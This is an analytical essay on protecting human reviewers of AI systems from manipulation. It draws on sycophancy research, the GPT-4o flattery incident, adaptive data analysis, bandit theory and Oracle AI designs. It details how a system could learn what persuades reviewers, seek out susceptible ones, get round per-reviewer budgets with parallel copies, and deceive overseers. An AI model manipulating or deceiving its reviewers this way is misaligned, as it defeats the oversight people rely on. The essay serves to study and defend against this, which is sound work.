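# Limiting how much an AI system can optimise against any single human reviewer

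## Why repeated access to one reviewer matters, and five ways to limit it

Companies that build or use AI systems rely on reviewers, people whose judgement decides whether a system's output, action or release goes through. During training, some reviewers compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. Others test a finished model before release and report anything that seems wrong. Others approve actions while a system is in use. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, commonly ask a person's permission before a consequential step. The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a primary safeguard, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

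Review works only if approval depends on merit. Reviewers make mistakes on their own, but a system can also cause mistakes by learning what persuades a particular reviewer and then supplying it. Each encounter with the same reviewer gives the system another chance to learn this. Five designs would remove those chances or make them less useful: fresh or rotating reviewers, a limit on total contact with each reviewer, limits on how much and how fast the two sides communicate, independent approval by several people, and hiding who the reviewer is. Hardly anyone has tested these designs on AI oversight, so most of the evidence comes from related research on persuasion, auditing and inspection.

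### How approval becomes the target

Selection alone can lead a system to manipulate reviewers, without any plan to do so. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours outputs that win a reviewer's approval, whatever their merit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the effect of this pressure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on people's ratings. The developer first fits a reward model, a program that predicts which answers raters prefer, and then trains the language model to score well on it without drifting too far from its starting point. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's predicted score and β is the optimisation pressure, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. A trait becomes more common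 exactly when it covaries positively with that multiplier across the answers the model gave before this training.

Suppose that one answer in five endorses a rater's mistaken belief, and that these answers score one point higher than the rest. Their share rises from 20% to about 40% at β = 1 and to about 65% at β = 2, even though the raters' preferences have not changed. A similar shift occurs without further training if a system drafts many answers and submits the one with the highest predicted score; increasing the number of drafts then has an effect like raising β. The pressure amplifies a bias already in the ratings, which Shapira and colleagues trace to raters who favour agreement over correction.

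OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which combined with other changes probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The clicks and the trial both erred towards flattery because they measured whether people liked the answers.

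A capable system can also plan its actions during a task to win approval. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if an agent can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect, it can choose its plans, explanations and timing so that problems go unnoticed. Training may teach this skill. Long before today's chatbots, Stuart Armstrong argued in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that a system that learns from human feedback will learn which responses are rewarded and build a detailed model of the people giving the rewards.

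### Four routes to a manipulated judgement

The most direct route is repeated contact with one person. The system searches adaptively, using the person's reaction to each attempt to choose the next one. Over some months it might discover that a certain reviewer approves any request that cites a passing test, or reads less closely late in the day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from 2026, adds that contact also builds trust. It imagines a politician who ignores an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, sees the state spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and decides it is wiser to listen next time. The adviser could have earned this trust without any such search, because it was right about many things before it lied about one. By then it also knew which kinds of evidence the politician found convincing.

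Pooled search combines reactions from many people instead of relying on one. Beth Barnes (2021) estimated in *Risks from AI persuasion* that, at $20 an hour, $100 million buys about 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by a question about what the person now believes. Pooled search most easily finds the population effect, the part of a message's influence that is the same for people in general. The rest is the person-specific effect, which depends on who receives the message. Pooled search can find some of that too, if the system sorts people into types and learns what works on each.

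In rehearsal, the system searches for effective arguments by testing them on a model of one or more people before it meets the real reviewer. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about AI and political power, explains that with a good enough simulation of someone, you can try many arguments on it and keep those that work. The simulation retains no memory of failed attempts, and the real person never learns of them.

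Finally, a single message may mislead a reviewer even if the AI system has had no feedback from anyone. The message could be ordinary, such as a forged test log that any competent reviewer would believe. It could also be an input that distorts judgement the way an optical illusion distorts sight, though whether such inputs exist for humans is unknown.

A system can easily combine these routes. It might learn general tactics from millions of users, practise them on a rough model of one reviewer, and then adjust them while talking to that reviewer. The routes differ in where the learning happens, and limiting contact with a reviewer can only interrupt what the system learns through that contact.

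### Five designs in a company with 20 reviewers

A company might run one AI system that submits 500 requests for approval in a working week, and employ 20 people to review them. If the company went by convenience, it would send every request to the reviewer who knows the system best, and that person would deal with the system 500 times a week.

Using fresh reviewers and rotating reviewers both change who reviews each request. A fresh reviewer is someone who has not dealt with this system, or this case, before. The company runs out of reviewers who are new to the system after 20 decisions, on the first morning. Reviewers who are new to a case last longer, since a request that one reviewer has refused can go to any of the other 19 when it comes back. But unless the next reviewer is told about the refusal, the system gets 19 more chances to find someone lenient. Rotation alone only spreads the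 contact across reviewers. Each reviewer then sees 25 requests a week, which is still well over a thousand a year.

A per-reviewer budget limits how often the system can interact with any one reviewer by capping the messages, minutes or decisions between them. With a cap of ten decisions a week, the 20 reviewers can handle 200 of the 500 weekly requests. The company must then hire 30 more reviewers, let the other 300 requests wait or leave those requests to automatic checks.

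Bandwidth and latency limits restrict how much information the system and a reviewer can exchange, and how fast. A bandwidth limit caps what the system can send and receive. For example, the company might limit the system to a 200-word form and return only "approved" or "refused". A latency limit enforces a delay between the system's message, the reviewer's response and the system's next message. If decisions reach the system only the following morning, it can revise a given request in response to feedback about five times a week, whereas a live chat would allow that many revisions in a few minutes.

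Independent sign-off requires several reviewers, say three, to approve each request without seeing or discussing the others' judgements. An argument that works on one person's weak point then has to work on two other people as well. However, each reviewer has more contact with the system, because 500 requests now need 1,500 judgements, or 75 a week for each reviewer, three times as many as under rotation alone. Combining sign-off with a budget therefore limits how many requests the company can clear. If each reviewer can make only ten decisions a week, that limit is 66 requests a week.

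Hiding reviewers' identities aims to make sessions unlinkable, so that the system cannot tell whether two sessions involved the same person. Every reviewer would appear under the same label, a program might reword their comments, and the system would carry no memory from one session to the next. Reviewers could then work with the system as often as before, but it could not combine what it learned about any one of them across sessions. If the system does keep a record of reactions without names, it can still learn what the 20 reviewers have in common.

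Most of these designs give up the reviewer's familiarity with the system. The expert testers at OpenAI who sensed that the April 2025 update was off spend a lot of time with each new model. A reviewer who has never used the system doesn't know how it normally behaves, and may miss a change that a reviewer familiar with it would notice.

### Where the proposals come from

This worry predates current AI systems. In the literature of the early 2010s, an Oracle AI is a confined system that can act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong feared that even such a system could "guess the weaknesses of each individual" and persuade people to release it. His precautions included restricting the Oracle's answers and resetting it after every run. An Oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" needs much longer to manipulate anyone, and the resets were meant to stop it from forming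 long plans. He also suggested putting the same question to several Oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one. This works like independent sign-off, but separates the machines instead of the people. He had less faith in restricting the information an Oracle receives, because a superintelligent system might deduce a great deal from any question. The same objection applies to attempts to hide a reviewer from an AI system.

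*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, by a writer who goes by niplav, is the fullest recent list. Its main recommendation is that an AI developer appoint "model whisperers", the only staff who may talk to a newly trained system, and give them no power over code, permissions or the model itself. A whisperer would exchange at most about one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after an hour's contact. Whisperers would work in pairs, with partners from very different backgrounds who could not talk to each other directly. One partner would have to approve each of the system's answers before the other saw it. The system would keep no long-term memory of its whisperers or their identities, and a weaker model would paraphrase their messages so that their writing style reveals less about them. The developer would prefer candidates with little or no online presence and would screen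 whisperers again every few months.

These rules include elements of nearly every design in the 20-reviewer company, but they tend not to rely on fresh reviewers. Instead, niplav concentrates contact on a few people and limits the damage a manipulated whisperer can do, including by barring whisperers from transferring to other posts in the company. The pairing is also looser than independent sign-off, because one partner filters what the other reads instead of both judging the same material separately.

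niplav states three assumptions, and the plan leans heavily on them. One is that neither people nor programs can easily detect manipulation; if they could, many other protections would become available. Another is that manipulation does not spread, so that a system which has persuaded Alice has not thereby equipped Alice to persuade Bob. Without that, a second reviewer adds little as soon as the two can talk. niplav allows for an exception in information that Alice would feel compelled to share with everyone. The remaining assumption is that persuasion takes time. Caps on minutes and messages are of little use against a message that works at once, and niplav is only fairly confident that none exists: ten common English words seem safe, five seconds of freely chosen audio much less so. The proposal comes with no trial. niplav suggests training a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands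 in for the human, and concedes that the strong model would probably find glitches peculiar to its target.

In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues proposed measures that look similar but are meant to reduce fatigue. These are enforced breaks, rotations that move people between tasks or between working with and without AI, and shifts that share long or high-stakes oversight among several people. People who approve one prompt after another stop attending to what they approve, and lose the skills that oversight needs. A schedule designed for rest could still return the same reviewer to the same system every morning, and the system would keep everything it had learned about that reviewer. But fatigue and manipulation are linked through training. When a tired reviewer accepts a fluent rationale, the developer counts the approval as a success, and the next version of the system produces more fluent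 rationales. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether an agent's style shifts as its overseer tires, which assumes that such shifts can be detected, whereas niplav assumes that manipulation is hard to detect.

### The dispute over whether access is the bottleneck

These designs can help only if access to people is scarce and a system needs it. A model that has read a great deal may be able to predict what people believe and want but have little practice in changing it, and getting that practice means paying people or waiting for them. An engineer can also restore a model to an earlier state and try another prompt, but a reviewer who has caught one clumsy attempt stays on guard. Barnes argues that because our ancestors gained from both manipulating others and resisting manipulation, there should be few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change someone's mind in a short talk.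 Friends and spouses probably have far more influence, which she attributes largely to hours of personal contact. The feedback is also poor, because what people say right after a conversation may not be what they believe, or act on, a week later.

The opposing view is that a system can learn to persuade a reviewer without repeated access to them. Barnes herself guesses that much of persuasion consists of standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of shared identity and sympathy, all of which carry over from one listener to the next. Her 30 million conversations would be expensive for a lone manipulator but not for a large AI company, and none of them would have to involve the reviewer in question. Simulating them would be cheaper still. A system might also win by knowing more and using that knowledge faster, with no special insight into its listener. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*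 (2024) proves that persuasive messages are computationally hard to find but easy to adopt once someone supplies them. This result is compatible with both views, because it leaves open whether a system has to search for those messages by talking to the reviewer.

Recent evidence has weakened the claim that AI systems lack social skill because they have had little practice. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) summarises four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems changed policy views and donation decisions more reliably than expert human persuaders did. That is fewer than three conversations per person on average, so the advantage did not depend on long acquaintance. But a reviewer differs from a member of the public with an opinion on policy, because the reviewer has a case file, a duty to be suspicious and the means to check claims.

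Sceptics of rehearsal answer that the simulation will be wrong on the points that matter. Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suspects that arguments are only a small part of persuasion, and points to cult leaders who worked through drugs, power games and group pressure. But the commenter admits to having no real argument against simulating someone and keeping what works.

The two camps may be describing different parts of a message's influence. A system can learn the population effect from anyone, so keeping it away from a particular reviewer does not prevent that learning. To learn the person-specific effect, it needs either contact with that reviewer or a good model of them. If most of the influence on a reviewer's decision is person-specific, and models of individuals are poor, all five designs should help the company with 20 reviewers. If most of it is common to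 everyone, rotation and anonymity protect very little, and the company has to limit what the system can send and require sign-off by people who do not share the same weaknesses.

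## Theory of adaptive search and what access limits leave open

### Two parts of an approach's success

The dispute over access turns on how much people differ from one another, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a system wants approval for requests that deserve refusal, and can choose among several approaches, such as citing a passing test, appealing to a deadline or burying the weak point in a long form. Let s(a, i) be the chance that approach a succeeds with reviewer i. Then

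s(a, i) = m(a) + d(a, i).

Here m(a) is the population effect, averaged over everyone who might review the request, and d(a, i) is the person-specific effect, the amount by which the effect on reviewer i differs from that average. For each approach, these differences average to zero across people.

Pooled search finds m because when a system tries approach a once on each of 1,000 strangers, their individual departures d(a, i) mostly cancel, and the success rate is close to m(a). Finding d(a, i) for a particular reviewer i still takes repeated contact with that reviewer or a good model of them.

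Fresh reviewers and per-reviewer budgets interfere only with learning d, so their value depends on how much d varies. Suppose ten approaches succeed 40% of the time on average, and their population effects, m, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a system that has learned m perfectly can pick an approach that works 55% of the time. A system with unlimited contact with one reviewer learns m + d and can pick the best approach for that person. If d has a standard deviation of 3 points, this raises success only to 56%, so cutting off repeated contact makes almost no difference. If the standard deviation is 10 points, success rises to 62%, and at 20 points it rises to 74%. The standard deviations in this example are invented, but persuasion experiments can measure the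 real ones.

Sending every request to a new reviewer even helps pooled search in one respect. It gives the system something close to a random sample of the population, which is a good basis for drawing conclusions about the population as a whole.

### How many trials a search needs

Reactions are noisy. A reviewer who approves 60% of a certain kind of request will sometimes refuse three in a row, so the system needs repeated trials to tell a good approach from a lucky one. Suppose there are K approaches, the best of them beats every other by at least a gap Δ, and the system will accept a chance δ of choosing wrongly. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on scoring machine-learning competitions, use a standard inequality that also fits this problem. If the system tries each approach n times, the chance that any of the K observed success rates lies more than ε from its true value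 is at most 2K·e^(−2ε²n). When every observed rate is within Δ/2 of the truth, the best approach also has the best observed rate. Setting ε = Δ/2 and solving for n gives

n = (2/Δ²)·ln(2K/δ) trials of each approach.

For ten approaches, a gap of 20 percentage points and a 10% risk of error, the number of trials per approach is 50 × ln(200), or about 265, which makes about 2,650 in total.

Suppose each reviewer has a lifetime limit of 20 decisions about this system. With one reviewer, the system can try each of its ten approaches only twice. If the best approach works 70% of the time and the other nine work 50% of the time, the system will identify the best one about 19% of the time, breaking ties at random, compared with 10% for a blind guess. The limit therefore keeps the system from reliably finding the best approach for that person. But 133 people with the same limit supply 2,660 trials.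 If they react alike, the system learns as much from them as it would from one person with no limit. If they react differently, it still learns which approach has the best average, but that approach will work poorly on some of them.

The 2,650 trials are a conservative upper bound on the number needed. In the 70% and 50% case, a closer calculation gives about 60 trials per approach, or 600 in all, which 30 people could supply. A system that drops approaches as they fall behind needs even fewer. The size of the gap matters most, because halving it to 10 points quadruples the upper bound to about 10,600 trials. Increasing the number of approaches from ten to 100 raises the bound for each only from 265 to about 380 trials, although the total rises to 38,000.

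For the company with 20 reviewers, a cap of ten decisions per reviewer per week allows 200 decisions a week. If the system could use every decision as a trial, it would reach 600 trials in three weeks and 2,650 in a little over 13. A cap that renews each week therefore slows pooled search but doesn't end it. In practice the search would take longer, because most requests are routine and a reviewer's approval of a sound request reveals little about which approach works.

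Pooled search takes more trials if the system also sorts people into types. With five equally common types that react differently, the ceiling is five times 2,650, or 13,250 trials, which takes 663 people at 20 decisions each. Most companies' review teams are smaller than that, but some developers have millions of users. The 30 million paid conversations that Beth Barnes estimates would be more than 2,000 times as many as the search needs. To use the result, the system must recognise a new reviewer's type, perhaps from a job title or a few lines of writing. Hiding the reviewer's identity could prevent this even if the search took place elsewhere.

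### When one susceptible reviewer is enough

A system can exploit some differences between reviewers without learning anything about them or tailoring its approach. Certain reviewers are lenient about nearly everything, and others are highly susceptible to an approach that fails on almost everyone else. The system can use the same approach on each new reviewer until it works on one.

Suppose 2% of people are highly susceptible to some approach. A system that meets one reviewer has a 2% chance of meeting such a person. If it meets 50 reviewers chosen at random, the chance that at least one is susceptible is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. For the company's 20 reviewers, it is 33%. Rotating reviewers and bringing in new ones therefore make it easier for the system to reach someone susceptible.

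How much that matters depends on what one mistaken approval can do. If the system seeks approval for many small purchases, susceptible people will make 2% of the decisions on average whether or not the company rotates its reviewers. With a permanent reviewer, susceptible people make either all of the decisions or none, while rotation spreads the same expected number of mistakes more evenly. But if a single approval can release a model or give an agent access to the open internet, the company should care about the chance of at least one mistaken approval, which rotation raises from 2% to 64% over 50 reviewers.

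A rule that makes the first refusal final would bring the chance of reaching a susceptible reviewer back to 2% for any single request, though a system with 50 different ways to reach the same goal could still make 50 requests. Independent sign-off helps more, because three reviewers chosen at random would all be susceptible only about eight times in a million, but repeated submission to new panels multiplies that chance too. The calculation assumes that susceptibility is a stable trait that the company cannot spot in advance. If it instead depends on tiredness or the time of day, a system with one permanent reviewer also gets many chances to reach that reviewer at a susceptible moment.

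### Why a reused test wears out

Machine-learning researchers face a version of the same problem. They train a program on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on a separate set, called the holdout or test set. The measurement is reliable as long as nobody used that test set to choose the program. But people often test a program, look at the score, change the program and test again. After many rounds the program may fit the quirks of those examples, in which case its score overstates how well it will do on new ones. Dwork and colleagues set out a general theory of this problem, adaptive data analysis, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

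Blum and Hardt studied it on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. Teams submit lists of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard ranks them by their scores on part of the hidden answers. Kaggle's main protections were to limit how often a team could resubmit and, to some extent, to round the scores. For a reviewer, these correspond to limits on the rate of contact and on bandwidth. Blum and Hardt call these measures poorly understood heuristics and give an attack that defeats them.

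The attacker submits k lists of random yes-or-no labels, keeps those that scored at least as well as a coin toss, and takes a majority vote among them on every label. The surviving lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages, even though the attacker has learned nothing about the task. In Blum and Hardt's simulation there were 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final list scored far better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. A rough calculation for 1,000 random lists puts the leaderboard score at about 61% accuracy, when the true figure is 50%. If the attacker had fixed 1,000 lists in advance and never combined them, there would have been at least a 90% chance that all their scores stayed within about 3.5 points of the truth. Blum and Hardt's proof shows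 that the attack still works when scores are rounded to the nearest 1.6 points.

In general, for a test set of n examples, the largest error grows like √(log k / n) over k entries fixed in advance, but it can grow like √(k/n) when the contestant uses earlier scores to choose later entries. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain the difference by drawing the contest as a tree. A score can take n + 1 values, and each value may lead the contestant to a different next entry. After k rounds the contestant could have reached any of about (n + 1)^k entries, and the test has to be accurate on all of them. The error depends on the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to k.

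Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, rules out most of the possible sequences of feedback. It keeps a record of a team's best score so far. If a new entry beats the record by more than a set margin, the team sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin, and this becomes the record. Otherwise the team sees the old record again and learns only that the entry did not improve by enough. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the record can change only about 20 times, however many entries the team sends. For k entries scored on n test examples, the error grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which rises very slowly with k.

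In the simulated attack, the Ladder's error was no larger than luck alone would produce among that many random lists. Blum and Hardt also reran a real contest with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and the Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's, so honest contestants lost little by getting less feedback. However, the Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best entry so far. Under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² arbitrary questions chosen adaptively. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents an attack that badly biases the original Ladder. A version that adds random noise to both the comparison and the released score resists it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) had already shown that methods from differential privacy, which use noise to limit what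 an answer reveals about any one example, can keep a test set usable over many rounds.

### From test sets to reviewers

Reviewers resemble test sets in some respects. A reviewer's quirks are like the accidents of a particular test set, and a fresh reviewer is like a new test set. A reviewer who explains every refusal in detail gives the system many branches to explore. Under a rule like the Ladder's, the system would get a new response only when a revised request was clearly better than the one before it, and otherwise it would get the same refusal again.

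Kaggle also decides the final ranking on a private part of the test set, and contestants do not see those scores until the competition ends. A company could similarly reserve some reviewers to judge only final versions, and never return their verdicts to the system. It would also have to treat all copies of the system as one contestant. Blum and Hardt point out that giving each team a separate Ladder works only if teams do not open several accounts, and a per-reviewer budget fails in the same way if ten copies of a model each get a separate budget.

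But people, unlike test sets, remember earlier attempts and react to them. A clumsy attempt may put a reviewer on guard, which makes every later trial harder and later reactions less comparable with earlier ones. A reviewer may also grow tired or come to trust the system, which makes later trials easier. The formulas cover neither case. They also depend on n, the number of examples behind each score, and a single human verdict has no obvious n. The theory therefore supports the claim that adaptive questioning makes a reviewer's verdicts unreliable faster than a fixed list of questions does, but it gives no usable estimate of the rate.

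Fresh reviewers are also more limited than fresh test sets. A new test set corrects an inflated score because it is drawn from the population the researcher cares about, but a new reviewer is drawn from the population of reviewers, and what reviewers approve on average is not the same as what has merit. If every competent reviewer would believe a certain forged log, the tenth reviewer will agree with the first and the forgery will go undetected. Adaptive data analysis therefore protects against learning d but not against a high m.

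Even for test sets, the damage in practice has been milder than the worst case. Hardt and Recht describe studies that rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had reused for years. Every model scored lower on the new pictures, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the drop was smaller for more accurate models. This suggests that overfitting to the old test was not the main cause, since the newest models, whose builders had the longest time to adapt to it, would then have dropped the most. Hardt and Recht suggest two partial reasons why the damage was mild. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so the tree has fewer distinct branches than it might, and researchers publish only clear improvements, which works like an informal Ladder. It is unclear how far these findings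 extend to AI oversight, because the people who built those models wanted programs that recognise pictures, whereas a system optimised for a reviewer's approval is rewarded however it obtains that approval.

Peer review of scientific papers is a closer case, although most of the reviewers studied are AI systems. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records, including controlled studies that used repeated feedback from an evaluator to tune manuscripts towards better assessments. Wang and colleagues conclude that one-off tests can overestimate the reliability of AI reviewers once authors can query them and adapt. They also caution that a higher score for the same science does not prove manipulation, because it may reflect clearer writing. These findings are weak evidence about human reviewers, because an AI reviewer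 that keeps no memory of earlier drafts behaves more like a test set than a human does.

### Why delay does little against parallel trials

A latency limit slows a search if each attempt has to wait for the reaction to the last one, but much of the searching described so far does not have to wait. A system could run all 2,650 trials at once and look at the results once. The attack with random labels also needs only one round of scores. Step-by-step feedback reduces wasted attempts, because the system can abandon a poor approach early. This helps a manipulative system, since each wasted attempt is a refusal and perhaps a report to a supervisor.

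Statisticians study this waste in the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, and the player's regret is the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. In the batched version, results arrive only at the end of each of a few batches, as they often do in clinical trials. For two options and T trials, Perchet and colleagues note in *Batched bandit problems* (2015) that on the order of log log T batches are enough to come close to the best possible worst-case regret. Log log T grows very slowly and is still below 3 for a million trials. Gao and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of options in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019). Their policy eliminates options batch by batch, and its regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible for any batched policy.

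When the gaps between options are fixed, a player needs somewhat more batches to match one who sees each result immediately. With B batches and T trials, the guarantee in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) is worse than the fully sequential one by a factor of about T^(1/B). For 10,000 trials, that factor is 100 with two batches, 10 with four and less than 3 with nine. About log T batches are enough to match instant feedback up to a constant factor, and at least about log T / log log T are necessary. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) describes a policy that performs similarly without being given the number of trials in advance and uses, on average, on the order of log log T batches.

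In the company with 20 reviewers, decisions reach the system the following morning. It submits about 100 requests a day, so 2,650 trials would take 27 working days, with results arriving on 26 mornings before the last batch. The natural logarithm of 2,650 is about 8, so by this rough measure the system has three times as many rounds of feedback as it needs, and the overnight delay hinders it very little. If the company released results weekly, the same search would take six batches and the factor would rise only to about 4. Constants that the theory leaves out could shift these figures, but a delay would have to last weeks before it seriously hampered a search spread over many requests.

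The policy from Gao and colleagues also lets a system run several searches side by side. Its batch sizes are fixed in advance and do not depend on the results, so many copies of the search can share one schedule. *Anonymous Bandits for Multi-User Systems* (2022) relies on this property. A system could use it to run a separate search for each type of reviewer and deliver the results for all of them together each morning.

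Delay slows the search much more when trials cannot run in parallel. One reviewer in one conversation can react to only one argument at a time. Running 2,650 trials on that person would take more than ten years at one exchange per working day, or 177 hours of contact at about one message every four minutes, the pace niplav proposes for model whisperers. A latency limit therefore mainly slows the learning of person-specific effects, and it complements a budget.

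A company can also reduce the number of fresh reviewers it needs by delaying feedback. Blum and Hardt describe a method by Dwork and colleagues whose error grows like √(r·log k / n), where r is the number of rounds in which the questioner adapts to earlier answers and k, the total number of questions, has little effect. The underlying technique is to split the data so that each round uses examples that played no part in earlier answers. In review, this would mean releasing verdicts once a month and assigning a different group of reviewers to each month. The system could submit any number of requests within a month, but no group would face attempts built on its own reactions. The company would need only 12 groups a year, rather than a new group for every decision as with instant feedback.

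### What a system can do with no feedback at all

Suppose the company went further and cut off all information about its reviewers. Engineers call a controller "open-loop" if it acts without sensing the state of the thing it controls, as a hand brake does, and "closed-loop" if it senses that state first, as a thermostat does. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much sensing can improve control.

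They measure control by entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe a state. A system equally likely to be in any of eight states has an entropy of three bits. A controller succeeds, in this sense, by making the final state more predictable than the initial one. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a sensing controller achieves. ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the initial state X and the controller's action C, meaning the number of bits about the state that the action reflects. Each bit the controller gathers adds at most one bit to the reduction possible without sensing.

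A coin under a cup illustrates the theorem. The coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller may turn it over or leave it. If the controller doesn't look, the coin remains equally likely to show either side, whatever the controller does. If the controller looks first, it gains one bit of information and can always finish with heads. This removes one bit of entropy, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

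Touchette and Lloyd's proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) rests on the observation that when a sensing controller chooses a particular action, it behaves exactly like a blind controller that always takes that action, except that it starts from a narrower range of states. Sensing removes I(X;C) bits of uncertainty on average, and the action can then remove no more than the best blind action could.

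For oversight, X is the state of the reviewer, including their beliefs, habits and weak points, and C is what the system sends. Fresh reviewers, budgets, bandwidth limits and hidden identities all reduce I(X;C). None of them reduces ΔH_open, the effect of messages that the system could send without knowing anything about this particular person, and that effect would remain in full even if a company cut I(X;C) to zero. Pooled search and rehearsal on a typical person help the system find the best of these messages without any contact with the reviewer. Touchette and Lloyd also prove that for a blind controller, one that has no information about X, the best single action does at least as well as any random mixture of actions. A system with no feedback can therefore send everybody the same well-chosen message.

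The theorem leaves open the possibility that a little information about a reviewer could do a lot of harm. John Wentworth asked more generally whether one bit of observation can unlock more than one bit of optimisation, and an example with a password shows that it can. Suppose a channel carries a million-bit message if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password, and otherwise delivers only a zero. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts, and so conveys about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen the password conveys a million bits, so 50 bits of observation have increased the sender's influence by almost a million bits.

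The two results do not conflict, partly because they measure different things. Touchette and Lloyd measure how predictable the final state becomes, while the password example counts how many outcomes the sender can choose among. The other reason is that ΔH_open is a maximum over every possible starting situation, including ones that favour the blind controller. Suppose a safe holds a million random bits and wipes them to zeros when someone enters a 50-bit password. A controller that sees the password can remove a million bits of entropy, while a blind guess removes almost none. But in one possible starting situation, the password is certain to be a particular string, and a controller that always enters that string removes the full million without looking. ΔH_open is therefore a million bits, and the theorem's upper limit is a million and fifty. That limit is correct, but it does not show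 how much the 50 bits helped in the situation the controller actually faced.

Reviewers may have passwords of this kind. One reviewer might approve anything that a certain former colleague has signed. A system needs only a few bits to learn this, so a bandwidth limit of a few bits per day would not stop it for long. If the system already has a profile of each of the company's 20 reviewers, learning which one is on duty takes only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and lets the system use everything in that profile.

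*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) replaces entropy with a general cost function, which is closer to what a company wants to know. Entropy measures only predictability, so a system that made reviewers refuse everything would count as a successful controller. The paper compares a sensing controller with the best blind one in the same starting situation. The improvement is at most some function of the mutual information, and this function starts at zero and never decreases. Under further conditions, the function lies below a straight line, but that line can be very steep. To cover a case like the safe, it would have to allow 20,000 bits of effect for each bit observed.

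Bania also notes that Touchette and Lloyd's bound becomes very weak over several steps, because it omits the link between earlier observations and the present action. A system that deals with one reviewer for months depends on that link, so adding up the bits exchanged at each meeting does not give a safe limit on what the system can do by the end. A company would have to measure what access limits leave open by letting the system send its best message to reviewers it has never met and recording how often they wrongly approve.

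## Theory of narrow channels and single-episode systems

Keeping a system ignorant of its reviewers does not weaken a message that works on almost anyone. A company might instead guard against such a message by permitting so few messages that a person can check each one in advance, or by arranging the rewards so that the system gains nothing by influencing its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops a version of each approach for Oracles, which are confined systems that only answer questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one message it could write would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

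### A short list of permitted answers

The low-bandwidth Oracle must choose its answer from a list L, which its designers have checked for anything that might lead to the Oracle's release. One choice conveys at most log₂|L| bits, where |L| is the number of answers on the list. A choice between yes and no therefore conveys at most one bit, and a choice among 32 answers at most five. The 200-word form in the company with 20 reviewers is a much wider channel. Even if every word had to come from a vocabulary of 1,000, the form could carry nearly 2,000 bits, and nobody could read all the possible forms in advance. Designers who cannot write out a list may instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. niplav's guess that ten common English words are safe is an estimate of this kind.

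The number of bits measures how many answers the system can choose among, but it doesn't measure the consequences of those answers. If a company launches a product whenever the Oracle answers "yes", one bit decides the launch. Whoever checks the list therefore has to consider what people will do with each answer.

The Oracle's reward must also depend on a single episode, which covers one question, its answer and the outcome that determines the score. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company comes r-th, the Oracle receives

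R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. The episode then ends, and nothing that happens later affects this reward. Without that rule, the Oracle might accept a lower score today in order to steer its readers towards something more rewarding later, through a series of answers that each look harmless.

Finally, reading the answer should not change which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank answer, ∅, on the list and call a question "top answer preserving" if

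arg max E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = arg max E[R(o′)].

Here o is the Oracle's answer, and each side picks out the answer o′ with the highest expected reward. On the left the Oracle stays silent, and on the right people read o. The question about shares may fail this test, because investors who trust the Oracle could push up the price of whichever company it names. Asking which of 32 bridges has the worst corrosion passes the test, as long as engineers measure all the bridges before they repair any.

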